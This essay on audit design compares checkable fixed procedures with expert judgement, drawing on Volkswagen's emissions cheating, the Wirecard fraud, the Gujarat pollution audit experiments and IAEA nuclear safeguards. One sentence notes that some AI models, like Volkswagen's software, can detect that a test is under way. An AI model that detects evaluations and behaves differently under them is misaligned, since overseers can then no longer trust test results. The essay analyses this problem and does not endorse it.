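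The business magazine CFO reported that companies blamed AS 2 for high audit fees and said common interpretations of it promoted "work for work's sake" and a rigid checklist approach. The PCAOB replaced AS 2 with *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), or AS 5, which became compulsory for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. Gao and Zhang quote the board's admission that specific testing requirements were unnecessary and "could contribute to a checklist approach to compliance". Under AS 5, auditors concentrate on the matters most important to effective control and have more discretion over what to test.

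Auditing Standard No. 5 changed the wording on walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows a single transaction from its origin to its entry in the accounts. According to the PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals*, the new wording reduces the risk that walkthroughs become "just another step" that people perform without much understanding of why. An auditor who does a walkthrough without thinking meets the minimum requirement but may still fail to notice that the person who approved a payment also received it.

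The replacement of AS 2 is good evidence that a detailed standard can produce needless work, but weaker evidence that it erodes expertise. The companies that complained were paying the fees, and in Gao and Zhang's model a stricter standard raises fees whether or not it improves audits. So investors might have been better protected under AS 2 even though companies hated it. AS 2 also lasted only about three years, which is probably too short for auditors to lose much skill.

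Removing a rule also does not guarantee that auditors will use their judgement. Compliance Week reported that accounting experts did not expect AS 5 to end excessive auditing immediately, mainly because it did nothing about auditors' growing fear of liability. In practice, auditors who fear a lawsuit may prefer the steps that are easiest to defend, whereas in Gao and Zhang's model liability leads them to do exactly the right amount of work.

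*Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors' Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?* (Kang, Piercey and Trotman, 2019) reports experiments suggesting that a rule meant to protect auditors' judgements from second-guessing may push them further towards traditional procedures, even when they believe newer ones work better. In a further experiment with experienced auditors, the effect persisted even when the firm's national office had affirmed that the procedures were reasonable. Auditors who are allowed to use judgement may therefore still choose the procedure that looks safest in the audit file, perhaps because they expect others to judge what is reasonable by what is customary.

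### Nguyen's argument about experts and outsiders

Gao and Zhang attribute the loss of expertise to its falling financial return. In *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that demands for justification can weaken expertise even when no money is involved. He focuses mainly on "public transparency", in which experts open their work to assessment by people outside their field.

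His argument has four premises:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Many of the reasons on which experts act are not available to non-experts.
3. The demand for transparency therefore puts pressure on experts to justify themselves in terms that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts, to varying degrees, what experts do and what they say about it.

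The first premise is close to a definition, and most of the argument depends on the second, which Nguyen supports in two ways. Some expert reasoning is fully explicit but takes training to assess. A statistician can lay out every step of an argument that someone kept running tests until one produced the desired result, and most people still couldn't tell whether the argument was right. Other expertise is tacit, so experts can't fully put it into words. An experienced paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention, from some combination of its skin tone, movement and eye contact. Philosophers disagree about how much expertise is tacit, but Nguyen's argument requires only that an important part of it is.

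The third premise describes what happens when outsiders control funding. The National Endowment for the Arts, which funds art in the United States, could have defended its choice of plays by saying that they were daring or brilliant. But members of Congress could not tell a sincere artistic judgement from a favour to friends. Nguyen, drawing on a history by the sociologist Jennifer Lena, recounts how critics in Congress accused the agency of mishandling funds because the plays had sold few tickets. Anyone can understand ticket sales, though they are a poor measure of artistic merit.

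For the fourth premise, Nguyen distinguishes three ways experts respond. They are easier to see in the case of the engineer on the audit team who senses that a group of developers hides bad news from its managers.

The engineer might resort to deception, pulling that group's test logs because of a few nervous glances but writing in the file that the group came up in a routine sample. This leaves the engineer's skill intact but makes the record false. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose 2002 lectures are Nguyen's starting point, worried about this response.

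If reviewers can check the sampling for themselves, the engineer may have to accept limitation and examine only groups chosen for reasons the reviewers would accept. The hunch can still help the engineer choose among those groups. Under what Nguyen calls guidance, the engineer goes further and starts using the reviewers' criteria to decide what matters. After a few years of this, the engineer may no longer notice the glances. This resembles the loss of expertise in Gao and Zhang's model, but it comes from a change in what the expert cares about.

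Nguyen's evidence for guidance comes mostly from people who work under published scores. He cites research by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on rankings of American law schools. At first, administrators weighed the rankings against other things they valued. Within a decade, most seemed to have made the rankings their main goal. This shows that an outside measure can replace an expert's own aims, but the effect could be weaker on auditors, who fill in workpapers rather than compete for students as law school deans do.

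The argument also has less force where outsiders can recognise success. Nguyen calls such a result a "litmus test", and gives the example that good bridge-builders build bridges that don't fall down. A stock count is similar. Trouble arises when outsiders mistake a poor test for a good one. For much of its existence, the rating organisation Charity Navigator judged charities largely by how little they spent on their own staff and administration. Donors could understand that measure and accountants could check it, but a charity that spends too little on itself can't hire the specialists it needs. Nguyen admits in his summary of the article that he relied on the rating for years because he knew too little about charities to see what was wrong with it.

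Nguyen considers it less intrusive to judge experts only by their results than to examine their reasons. For the reason Knechel gave, regulators can rarely judge auditors by results alone, so they are left with examining auditors' reasons.

### Can fellow experts do the checking?

One reply to Nguyen is that auditors write their files for other experienced auditors, who can follow reasons a shareholder could not. Nguyen accepts much of this. He calls checking by fellow experts "the gentlest form of surveillance" and prefers it to direct checking by the public.

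He doesn't think it removes the problem, because experts specialise. A reviewer who has spent a career on banks may misread the work of a team that has audited grain traders for ten years. Even two groups with identical training develop their own history and shorthand, and each misses some of what the other understands.

Having a second expert check an auditor's judgement works better for reasoning that is explicit but difficult than for tacit knowledge. A second statistician can find the flaw in an argument that the public cannot follow, but a second engineer cannot confirm the nervous glances that the first one noticed.

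Better records can narrow this gap. Compliance Week reported that Robert Pozen, who chaired an SEC advisory committee on financial reporting, wanted companies and auditors to record the options they considered and the reasons for their choice at the time instead of afterwards. An engineer could then honestly record that the team pulled the logs because the answers sounded rehearsed. A fellow auditor might well accept that hunch as a reason to look further, but still insist on seeing the logs before accepting any conclusion. Much of the pressure Nguyen describes comes from reviewers who demand proof at both stages.

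Nguyen argues that appointing expert regulators doesn't remove the choice between trust and transparency, because the public then faces the same choice about the regulators. If the regulators rely on their own judgement, outsiders can't follow it either, and some regulators may hope for a well-paid job in the industry they oversee. If the public forces them to justify every decision in simple terms, they lose the use of their expertise, as the people they regulate do. Reviewers who are closer to the work will understand it better, but outsiders will have less reason to believe they are impartial.

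### Judgement that hides bias

A more serious objection is that unexplained judgement can conceal prejudice as well as skill. Nguyen agrees, and gives an example from his own profession. Philosophy departments used to hire largely on an intuitive sense of who was "good at philosophy", which helped to keep the profession dominated by white men. Each decision could seem like expert judgement to the people making it. He also cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, a strong critic of simple metrics, who found that plain numbers were sometimes necessary to expose such bias.

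Bias can make an auditor's reports misleading even if nobody has captured the auditor. In the example at the start, if a free auditor catches 80% of defects at most companies but only 20% at companies whose managers remind the auditor of old colleagues, a clean report on one of those companies leaves a 17.4% chance of a defect, compared with 13.6% after the fixed test. The auditor is sincere and would pass any check for financial ties. The reader can't tell which clean reports to discount, and the auditor probably can't either.

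Nguyen concedes in his abstract that "transparency roots out corruption", but he objects that it removes good judgement too, because both depend on reasons that experts don't have to explain. Outsiders often can't tell an expert who is responding to something subtle from one who is doing a friend a favour. He therefore wants closer checking where the stakes are high and corruption is likely. Audits often meet both conditions, since investors may lose a great deal and the audited company usually pays the fee. His argument therefore allows for tighter rules for auditors than for paediatricians.

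He suggests that transparency works best as "occasional intervention and not a constant regime". An inspector who opens one audit file in ten comes fairly close to this. But auditors don't know which file the inspector will choose, so they have to write all ten as if each will be read. Occasional inspection saves the inspector time but may leave auditors under much the same pressure to choose steps that look good on paper.

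## What happens when the auditee knows the test

An audited company can usually read the same standards that inspectors use to check its auditor's work. Even without them, a company that has had the same auditors for years knows roughly which invoices they ask for and when they come to count the stock. It can prepare for those steps and neglect everything else.

The fixed test in the earlier example caught 40% of serious defects, so a clean report brought the chance of a defect down from 20% to 13.6%. Suppose that defective companies now learn the test and prepare for it without repairing anything, which cuts its detection rate to 10%. After a clean report, the chance of a defect is

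(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 19.1%

which is hardly below where the reader started. A reader who doesn't know about the preparation will go on believing 13.6%. The comparison with free judgement changes too. Companies would have to capture about 93% of the auditors who use free judgement, instead of 52%, before those auditors' clean reports became as uninformative as this. That figure flatters free judgement a little, because companies can also learn a particular auditor's habits.

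Some companies prepare for a known test by repairing the defect, as the test's writers hoped. Others improve only what the test measures, and a few forge the evidence. The table adds hypothetical figures for repair and for perfect forgery.

| What defective companies do | Companies that get a clean report | Chance of a defect after a clean report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 88% | 13.6% |
| Half of them repair the defect | 91.5% | 6.6% |
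| All prepare only for the test | 94% | 19.1% |
| All forge the evidence | 96% | 20.8% |

The pass rate rises in every case, and it rises most when companies forge. An outsider who sees more companies passing therefore can't tell whether they have improved. If forgery is perfect, a clean report slightly raises the probability that a company is forging, because forgers always pass while 5% of sound companies fail through false alarms.

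### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US regulators test a new diesel car in a laboratory, where it runs on rollers through a set sequence of speeds called the FTP-75 cycle. The sequence is public, and a second laboratory should get much the same result from the same car. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software on certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a common air pollutant, at up to 40 times the standard.

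The laboratory readings were accurate. The cars did emit little NOx on the rollers, so a regulator who repeated the test to check for a mistake would have seen them pass again.

The evidence against them came from road tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. The award for the project was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

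Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that one car exceeded the US standard for NOx on the road by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Their summary did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified both as Volkswagens. On the laboratory cycle, the same two cars emitted about half the limit and a little over a third of it. Cold engines usually emit more NOx, but the team measured road emissions with warm engines, so cold starts could not explain the difference. A scan of the cars also found no fault codes. The third car tested used the same type of emissions treatment as one of the Volkswagens and met the standard on every route except the hilly rural one, which suggests that the technology could have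 met it in most driving.

None of this proved that anyone had cheated, and Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. But regulators now had a discrepancy to explain. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the study prompted the questions that led regulators to the software. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the report. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, wrote that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen had admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles.

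The road test revealed more than the laboratory test, but it is much harder to repeat. In three laboratory runs, one of the Volkswagens emitted an average of 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.002. On a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the same car averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.21, and it met the emissions standard on some flat stretches under cruise control. A manufacturer that wanted to dispute the result could have chosen an easy road and recorded emissions within the standard.

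Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already amending the rules to make road tests part of the approval of new models (ICCT, 2014). The EU made road tests compulsory for new models from September 2017, alongside the laboratory test. Its rules set broad limits on the speeds, hills and temperatures of a valid trip instead of one exact sequence, which makes the test harder for software to recognise. At first, the rules also let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, partly because portable equipment is less precise.

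### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Volkswagen's cars produced true readings under unrepresentative conditions, whereas at Wirecard, a German payments company, the evidence was false. Wirecard reported large profits from three partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly processed card payments on its behalf and paid what they owed into escrow accounts run by a trustee. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* put this business at half of Wirecard's revenue on paper and all of its profits. To find out whether the profits were real, an auditor had to check whether the money was in the escrow accounts.

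Alkhatib (2025), in *Prosecution calls for up to 10 years' jail for S'porean*, uses court documents to explain how Wirecard's auditor, EY, was sent the first false letters. On 23 February 2016, EY asked the trustee, Citadelle Corporate Services in Singapore, to confirm all the balances it held for Wirecard at the end of 2015. In March, Citadelle's director, R. Shanmugaratnam, received draft wording from Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer. Shanmugaratnam copied it onto Citadelle's letterhead and, on 29 March, e-mailed EY three letters stating sums that Citadelle did not hold.

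The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that the trustee almost revealed the truth that month because people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had not coordinated what they would say. Wirecard managers hurried to explain his statement away, and he then confirmed to EY that he held the cash. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026), he issued 13 false letters in all, for more than €1.1 billion. A court sentenced him to 10 years in prison and a businessman who had instigated five of the letters to six and a half years. Both men said they would appeal.

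EY had therefore obtained written confirmation from an outside custodian, which the 1939 rules accepted after McKesson. But between 2016 and 2018 it did not check with OCBC, the Singapore bank where the money was supposedly held, according to unnamed sources in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. The newspaper calls a direct check with the bank routine, while EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws. In Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor*, EY partner Christian Orth acknowledges that for years the auditors did not ask for bank statements for the trust accounts, but maintains that relying on the trustees complied with auditing rules. If he is right, an inspector who compared the file with the rules would have had no reason to object.

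The auditors could not have caught the false letters by comparing them with Wirecard's books. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), which Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned after accusations in the press, explains how the company recorded the escrow money. Each quarter, Wirecard booked a single sum to match the balance in the trustee's letter, instead of entering individual payments. This left almost no way for the letters and the books to differ, and KPMG found no discrepancies between them.

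KPMG also asked for statements from the bank, but the trustee had ended the relationship and no longer replied. That left about €1 billion of payments unverified, and KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the revenues existed. Wirecard, however, maintained in its *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the revenues had been verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts", and it listed the balance confirmations among the documents it had provided.

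By then, Wirecard claimed that a new trustee had moved the money to two banks in the Philippines. A branch employee at one of them told KPMG in person that the bank held the balances for Wirecard. EY supplied scans of written confirmations from both banks, but KPMG would not vouch for them until it heard directly from the banks' central departments, and the pandemic had delayed those replies. KPMG also compared more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 with the partners' statements and found differences of at most 0.017%, though it stressed that this work was unfinished. Wirecard's administrator later found that the partner business probably did not exist, in which case the close match showed only that the false records were consistent with each other.

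In 2020, EY tried a test that was much harder to fake than a confirmation letter, because Wirecard would need the money to pass it. EY asked the company to transfer €440 million out of the accounts in four instalments. The money did not arrive, and senior managers at the banks admitted to EY that their confirmations were "spurious". Wirecard announced on 22 June that €1.9 billion was missing, according to ESMA, the EU's markets regulator.

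The former chief executive, Markus Braun, denies the charges. He says the business was real and others diverted its profits, but finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) quotes the presiding judge in Munich as seeing no indication that the business existed. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives 14 January as the verdict date.

Asking the bank directly is safer than asking a trustee, but only if the auditor finds the bank's address independently. During the fraud at the Italian food company Parmalat, the company directed its auditors to send a confirmation request to an address that belonged to one of its lawyers (Fortune, 2020).

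### Keeping the auditee from preparing

Auditors can make preparation harder by hiding part of the test until it is too late to prepare. But it is difficult to hide something from the auditee without also hiding it from the public, so each of these defences makes the audit somewhat harder for outsiders to check.

ISA 240, the IAASB's standard on fraud, requires auditors to include an element of unpredictability when they choose which procedures to perform, when and how extensively, and US standards contain a similar rule. People who know the usual procedures are better able to hide a fraud from them, so an auditor might test an account that is normally too small to matter, or change the date of a visit. The standard can't prescribe specific surprises, because companies would then prepare for them, so it leaves the choice to the auditor's professional judgement. An inspector can check little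 more than whether the auditor did something different from last year. An auditor who is short of time could satisfy the inspector with a surprise visit to a branch where nobody expects a problem.

The record of an unannounced visit can show who went, when they went and what they counted, and another auditor may be able to repeat the count. But nobody can confirm from the file that the company had no warning, because a phone call the evening before would leave no trace in it. Readers have to trust the auditor's independence on that point. An unannounced visit also helps only if the auditor goes where the evidence is. Turning up unannounced at Wirecard's offices, for example, would have revealed little about a bank account in Singapore.

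Random samples cost the least checkability, because the auditor can publish the method beforehand and the selection afterwards. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 invoices are false and the auditor checks 25 at random. The chance of picking at least one false invoice is about

1 − 0.9²⁵ = 93%

If the company knows which 25 items the auditor will pick, it can put those in order, and the auditor's chance of finding a problem falls to zero. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor picks every 40th invoice starting from number 452, which is a surprise only if the company cannot guess the starting number. A reviewer who reads the recorded number can't tell whether the auditor drew three samples and kept the least troublesome one. Taking the starting number from a public lottery draw would remove most of that doubt.

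The auditor has to randomise the part of the test that the auditee has prepared for. The regulator had to vary the driving to expose Volkswagen's software, because any affected car, even one chosen at random, would have passed the laboratory test. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). A random choice among the trustee's letters would only have produced another false letter. In its unfinished work on December 2019, KPMG planned to ask a sample of merchants directly to confirm their transactions, which would have checked the records with people outside the group that supplied them.

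An examiner can also announce the subject of a test but withhold the questions, as schools do. This prevents rehearsed answers, but outsiders can't tell whether a company passed because the questions were easy, and a company that fails can't show them that the questions were unfair. Each use of the test reveals some questions to the auditee, so the examiner has to keep writing new ones, which makes it hard to compare one year's results with the next. Publishing old questions lets outsiders judge past tests, and cryptographic commitments can show that the examiner did not change the current questions after seeing the answers. Withholding questions does little good if the auditee can detect that a test is under way, as Volkswagen's software could and some AI models can.

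Readers must also trust the examiner to keep the questions secret. In the running example, suppose the test catches 40% of defects when the questions are secret and 10% when the company has seen them. If half the defective companies obtain the questions, the test catches 25% of defects on average, and a company with a clean report still has a 16.5% chance of having a defect.

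## What experiments and inspection regimes have found

Wirecard and Volkswagen passed tests that they knew in advance, but nobody can say for certain whether an auditor free to choose the tests would have done better. To find out whether a fixed procedure helps or hinders, researchers have to give comparable auditors the same task with and without it. They have done this in a few experiments on fraud checklists and pollution inspections. Nuclear inspections offer a less controlled comparison, because inspectors worked under one set of rules for two decades, missed a weapons programme, and then changed the rules.

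### Fraud checklists in the laboratory

Many audit firms give their staff a questionnaire about "red flags", the warning signs of fraud, such as a dispute with the previous auditor or managers whose bonuses depend on reported profit. A reviewer can quickly check whether every question has an answer.

In 1989 the accounting researcher Karen Pincus published an experiment on whether a questionnaire about warning signs helps auditors detect fraud. She asked auditors to judge the possibility of fraud from case materials, and gave only some of them the questionnaire. One case involved a material fraud and another did not. The auditors with the questionnaire considered a wider range of warning signs, and differed less from one another in the signs they considered. The two groups did about equally well on the honest company, but the auditors without the questionnaire did better on the fraudulent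 one.

The group that used the questionnaire worked with the thoroughness and consistency that a standard-setter would want, but was worse at recognising the fraud than the other group. An inspector who compared the two groups' papers would probably still have preferred those of the questionnaire group.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, studied how auditors respond to fraud risk as well as how they assess it. They gave 69 auditors the facts of a real fraud that had led to SEC enforcement action. Each auditor rated the risk of fraud and then designed audit procedures in response. Some rated the risk using a standard checklist, organised by the risk categories in the US fraud standard of the time, and others had no checklist. Some designed their procedures using a standard audit programme, which is a ready-made list of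 procedures, and others started from scratch. Asare and Wright scored the procedures against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

In one experiment, auditors given a checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. Auditors given a standard audit programme designed less effective procedures than those without one, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist, who might have made up for the weakness. Better risk ratings would not have improved the procedures, because auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan more effective ones. They were, however, more inclined to consult a specialist.

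One possible reason why checklist users underrate fraud is that a form gives every question one line, although the questions differ greatly in importance. When researchers asked auditors to rank warning signs, the auditors gave them very different weights and put a dishonest client near the top. Suppose that one company in 50 is fraudulent, and that an auditor works through 40 questions and gets three bad answers, each of which is five times as likely at a fraudulent company as at an honest one. If the three signs are independent, the odds of fraud become

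1/49 × 5³ = 2.55

which is a probability of 72%. If the other 37 answers are equally likely at both kinds of company, they should change nothing. But an auditor who reads down the completed form sees 37 reassuring answers out of 40. Psychologists call this dilution, meaning that irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. Auditors in another experiment showed more of it when they used a decision aid than when they did not, even where the risk of fraud was high.

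The case that Asare and Wright used was fraudulent, so auditors who were suspicious of everyone would have scored well on assessing risk. Pincus's experiment partly answers this concern because it included an honest company, and the auditors without a questionnaire did no worse there. Asare and Wright also split 69 auditors among four combinations of tools, which left only about 17 for each. Everyone in both experiments knew they were supposed to think about fraud, whereas in the last week of a real audit, the form may be the only thing that makes a tired junior think about it.

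In these experiments, checklists immediately harmed the judgement of auditors who still had their expertise, whereas in Gao and Zhang's model a stricter minimum lowers quality only after expertise has declined. But the participants had no client to please and no fixed fee that would reward them for doing less work. Asare and Wright, like Pincus, measured how a checklist affects honest judgement, while most of the case for checkable procedures concerns auditors who have a reason to do too little or to ignore problems.

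### When the plant pays for its own pollution readings

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, created a system of third-party environmental audits because the regulator's inspections seemed to be failing. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured a set list of air and water pollutants, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board in a standard format.

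Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the system had strong safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and analysis at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

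Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
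- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "backchecks" were unannounced and covered the same pollutants at the same places, typically 10 days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

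Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

The results were most striking for suspended particles, an air pollutant with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit and placed 73% in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The backchecks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who only wanted to flatter clients would have had no reason to hide such low readings, so many auditors probably measured nothing and wrote down a number that would attract no attention.

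The table covers all eight pollutants in the analysis. The last row is a rough calculation from the figures above it. The calculation assumes that the backchecks are correct and that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within the limit.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to the backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
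| Gap, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really over it | 34% | 8% |

Under the old system, a regulator who knew nothing about a plant would have put the chance of a reading over the limit at 44%, and a clean report from the auditor would have lowered that only to 34%. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. But 39% of the particle readings that auditors reported at the reformed plants were still just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

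In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each one's reports under the old and new rules. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the difference was not simply due to better auditors moving to the reformed system.

The plants with reformed audits also polluted less. When the researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at these plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution and the rise of 2.7 percentage points in the share of readings within the limits were both too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many of them were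 still over the limit.

The regulator's enforcement habits explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A plant far over the limit therefore had much more to fear from an honest report than one slightly over. A few very dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the average effect. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11, though the researchers had evidence from other samples that the extreme readings were genuine.

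Auditors measured the same pollutants by the same methods under both systems. A dust reading is about as checkable as a stock count, but the regulator learned little from it under the old system because nobody went back to check. The experiment therefore compares two ways of running a fixed test, rather than a fixed test with free judgement. Under the old system the plant paid for the test and nobody repeated it, while under the new one the payment was independent and there was a real chance that someone would repeat the test.

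The researchers introduced the changes as a bundle, so they could not determine which ones produced the results. The results could be due to the auditors' greater independence, through random assignment and central payment, or to verification through backchecks. Pay for accuracy may have helped, because reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the start of that year might explain the rise. Backchecks may also have helped, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately when they had recently had a reading backchecked.

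The parts probably depended on one another. If backchecks had been the only change, a plant could still have chosen an auditor known for leniency. An auditor who was simply paid more could have kept the extra money or returned some of it to the plant.

The experiment has other limits. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, and the worst polluters may have been among them. Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day. The researchers also observed the reform for only two years, and they acknowledge that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

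### Random inspections and inspections on suspicion

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the regulator's own inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how they doubled the rate of inspection at one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Random assignment is the most accountable way to decide where inspectors go, because anyone can check it and managers cannot persuade officials to take their plant off the list.

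The plants received twice as many inspections but improved their compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself, which it concentrated heavily on the plants it suspected. When the regulator chose all its visits, half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten.

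Duflo and colleagues built a model to separate the effect of more visits from the effect of random ones. In the model, the regulator sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities, then simulated other policies. In the simulations, targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The regulator still had poor information, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

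An invented example shows how targeted inspections can find more violators than random ones and still miss some. Suppose that 10 plants in 100 are extreme violators, and that 6 of them are on the regulator's list of 20 suspects. Twenty random inspections would find 2 extreme violators on average. Inspecting the 20 suspects would find 6, three times as many, even though the other 14 plants on the list are not extreme violators. But the 4 violators missing from the list can carry on for years, and the regulator won't learn about them from its own results.

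Targeting probably worked particularly well in Gujarat because the regulator seldom punished small violations severely. A random visit to a plant slightly over the limit changed little. If every violation brought a heavy fine, random visits would be more effective because they would also deter small violations.

The finding that random visits turned up fewer extreme violators deserves more weight than the threefold difference, because the researchers observed it directly, while the threefold difference depends on a model that assumes the regulator is trying to reduce pollution. If officials went easy on plants that paid them bribes, they might also visit some plants often and others hardly at all. An outsider who saw only the list of inspections could not tell whether the regulator was well informed or corrupt.

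The two experiments gave discretion to different people over different things. Under the old audit system, auditors could in practice choose what number to write down, and the plants that paid them benefited from low numbers. In the inspection experiment, the regulator chose which plants to visit and did not depend on fees from them. A regulator could therefore reasonably apply both lessons by letting officials decide where to send inspectors and requiring inspectors to report exactly what their instruments read.

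### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. It drew up a standard agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the early 1970s. Under this agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it, and inspectors verify the declaration. They count and weigh items, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits.

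The core of the method is an account much like the one for a warehouse. For each area of a nuclear plant, the inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for":

(opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, sends out 30 kg and has 109 kg at the end, then 1 kg is unaccounted for. This might be measurement error or theft, so inspectors compare it with the error they expect from the instruments. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. For plutonium, the IAEA sets this at 8 kg.

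The type and amount of declared material largely determined how often inspectors came, regardless of any suspicions about the government. Countries with large civil nuclear industries, such as Japan, West Germany and Canada, therefore received much of the inspection effort. This was a poor way to find a secret weapons programme, but governments liked it because they could estimate in advance how much inspection to expect and could see that the same formula applied to their neighbours.

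Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted these inspections. Inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and accounted for the material there, most recently in November 1990. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. With intelligence from other governments, they uncovered a large programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at sites Iraq had never declared, and some at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings close to those the inspectors had been visiting.

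The inspectors' earlier count was correct. The declared fuel was where Iraq said it was, and anyone who repeated the count would have confirmed it. But the account covers only declared material, so uranium that Iraq had never declared could not show up as missing. The bank's fixed test of the bakery chain missed unreported debt for the same reason.

Counting declared material had some use. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract weapons-grade uranium from the reactor fuel that inspectors were monitoring, and it had to plan around their visits. Bombing interrupted the work in January 1991. Iraq had also spent years enriching uranium in secret, probably partly because it thought it would be hard to take the declared fuel without being caught.

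The standard agreement had always given the IAEA the right and duty to ensure that safeguards covered all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use, including material the state had failed to declare. In practice, inspectors had kept almost entirely to declared sites, but this changed quickly after 1991. In 1992, the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more times than it had admitted. When the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

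In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. States that accept it must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. The IAEA also began to assess each state as a whole, an approach it later named the "state-level concept". Analysts work out how a country could plausibly obtain material for a weapon. They then combine its declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade records and information from other governments to decide where inspectors should look. Two countries with identical reactors may therefore be inspected differently.

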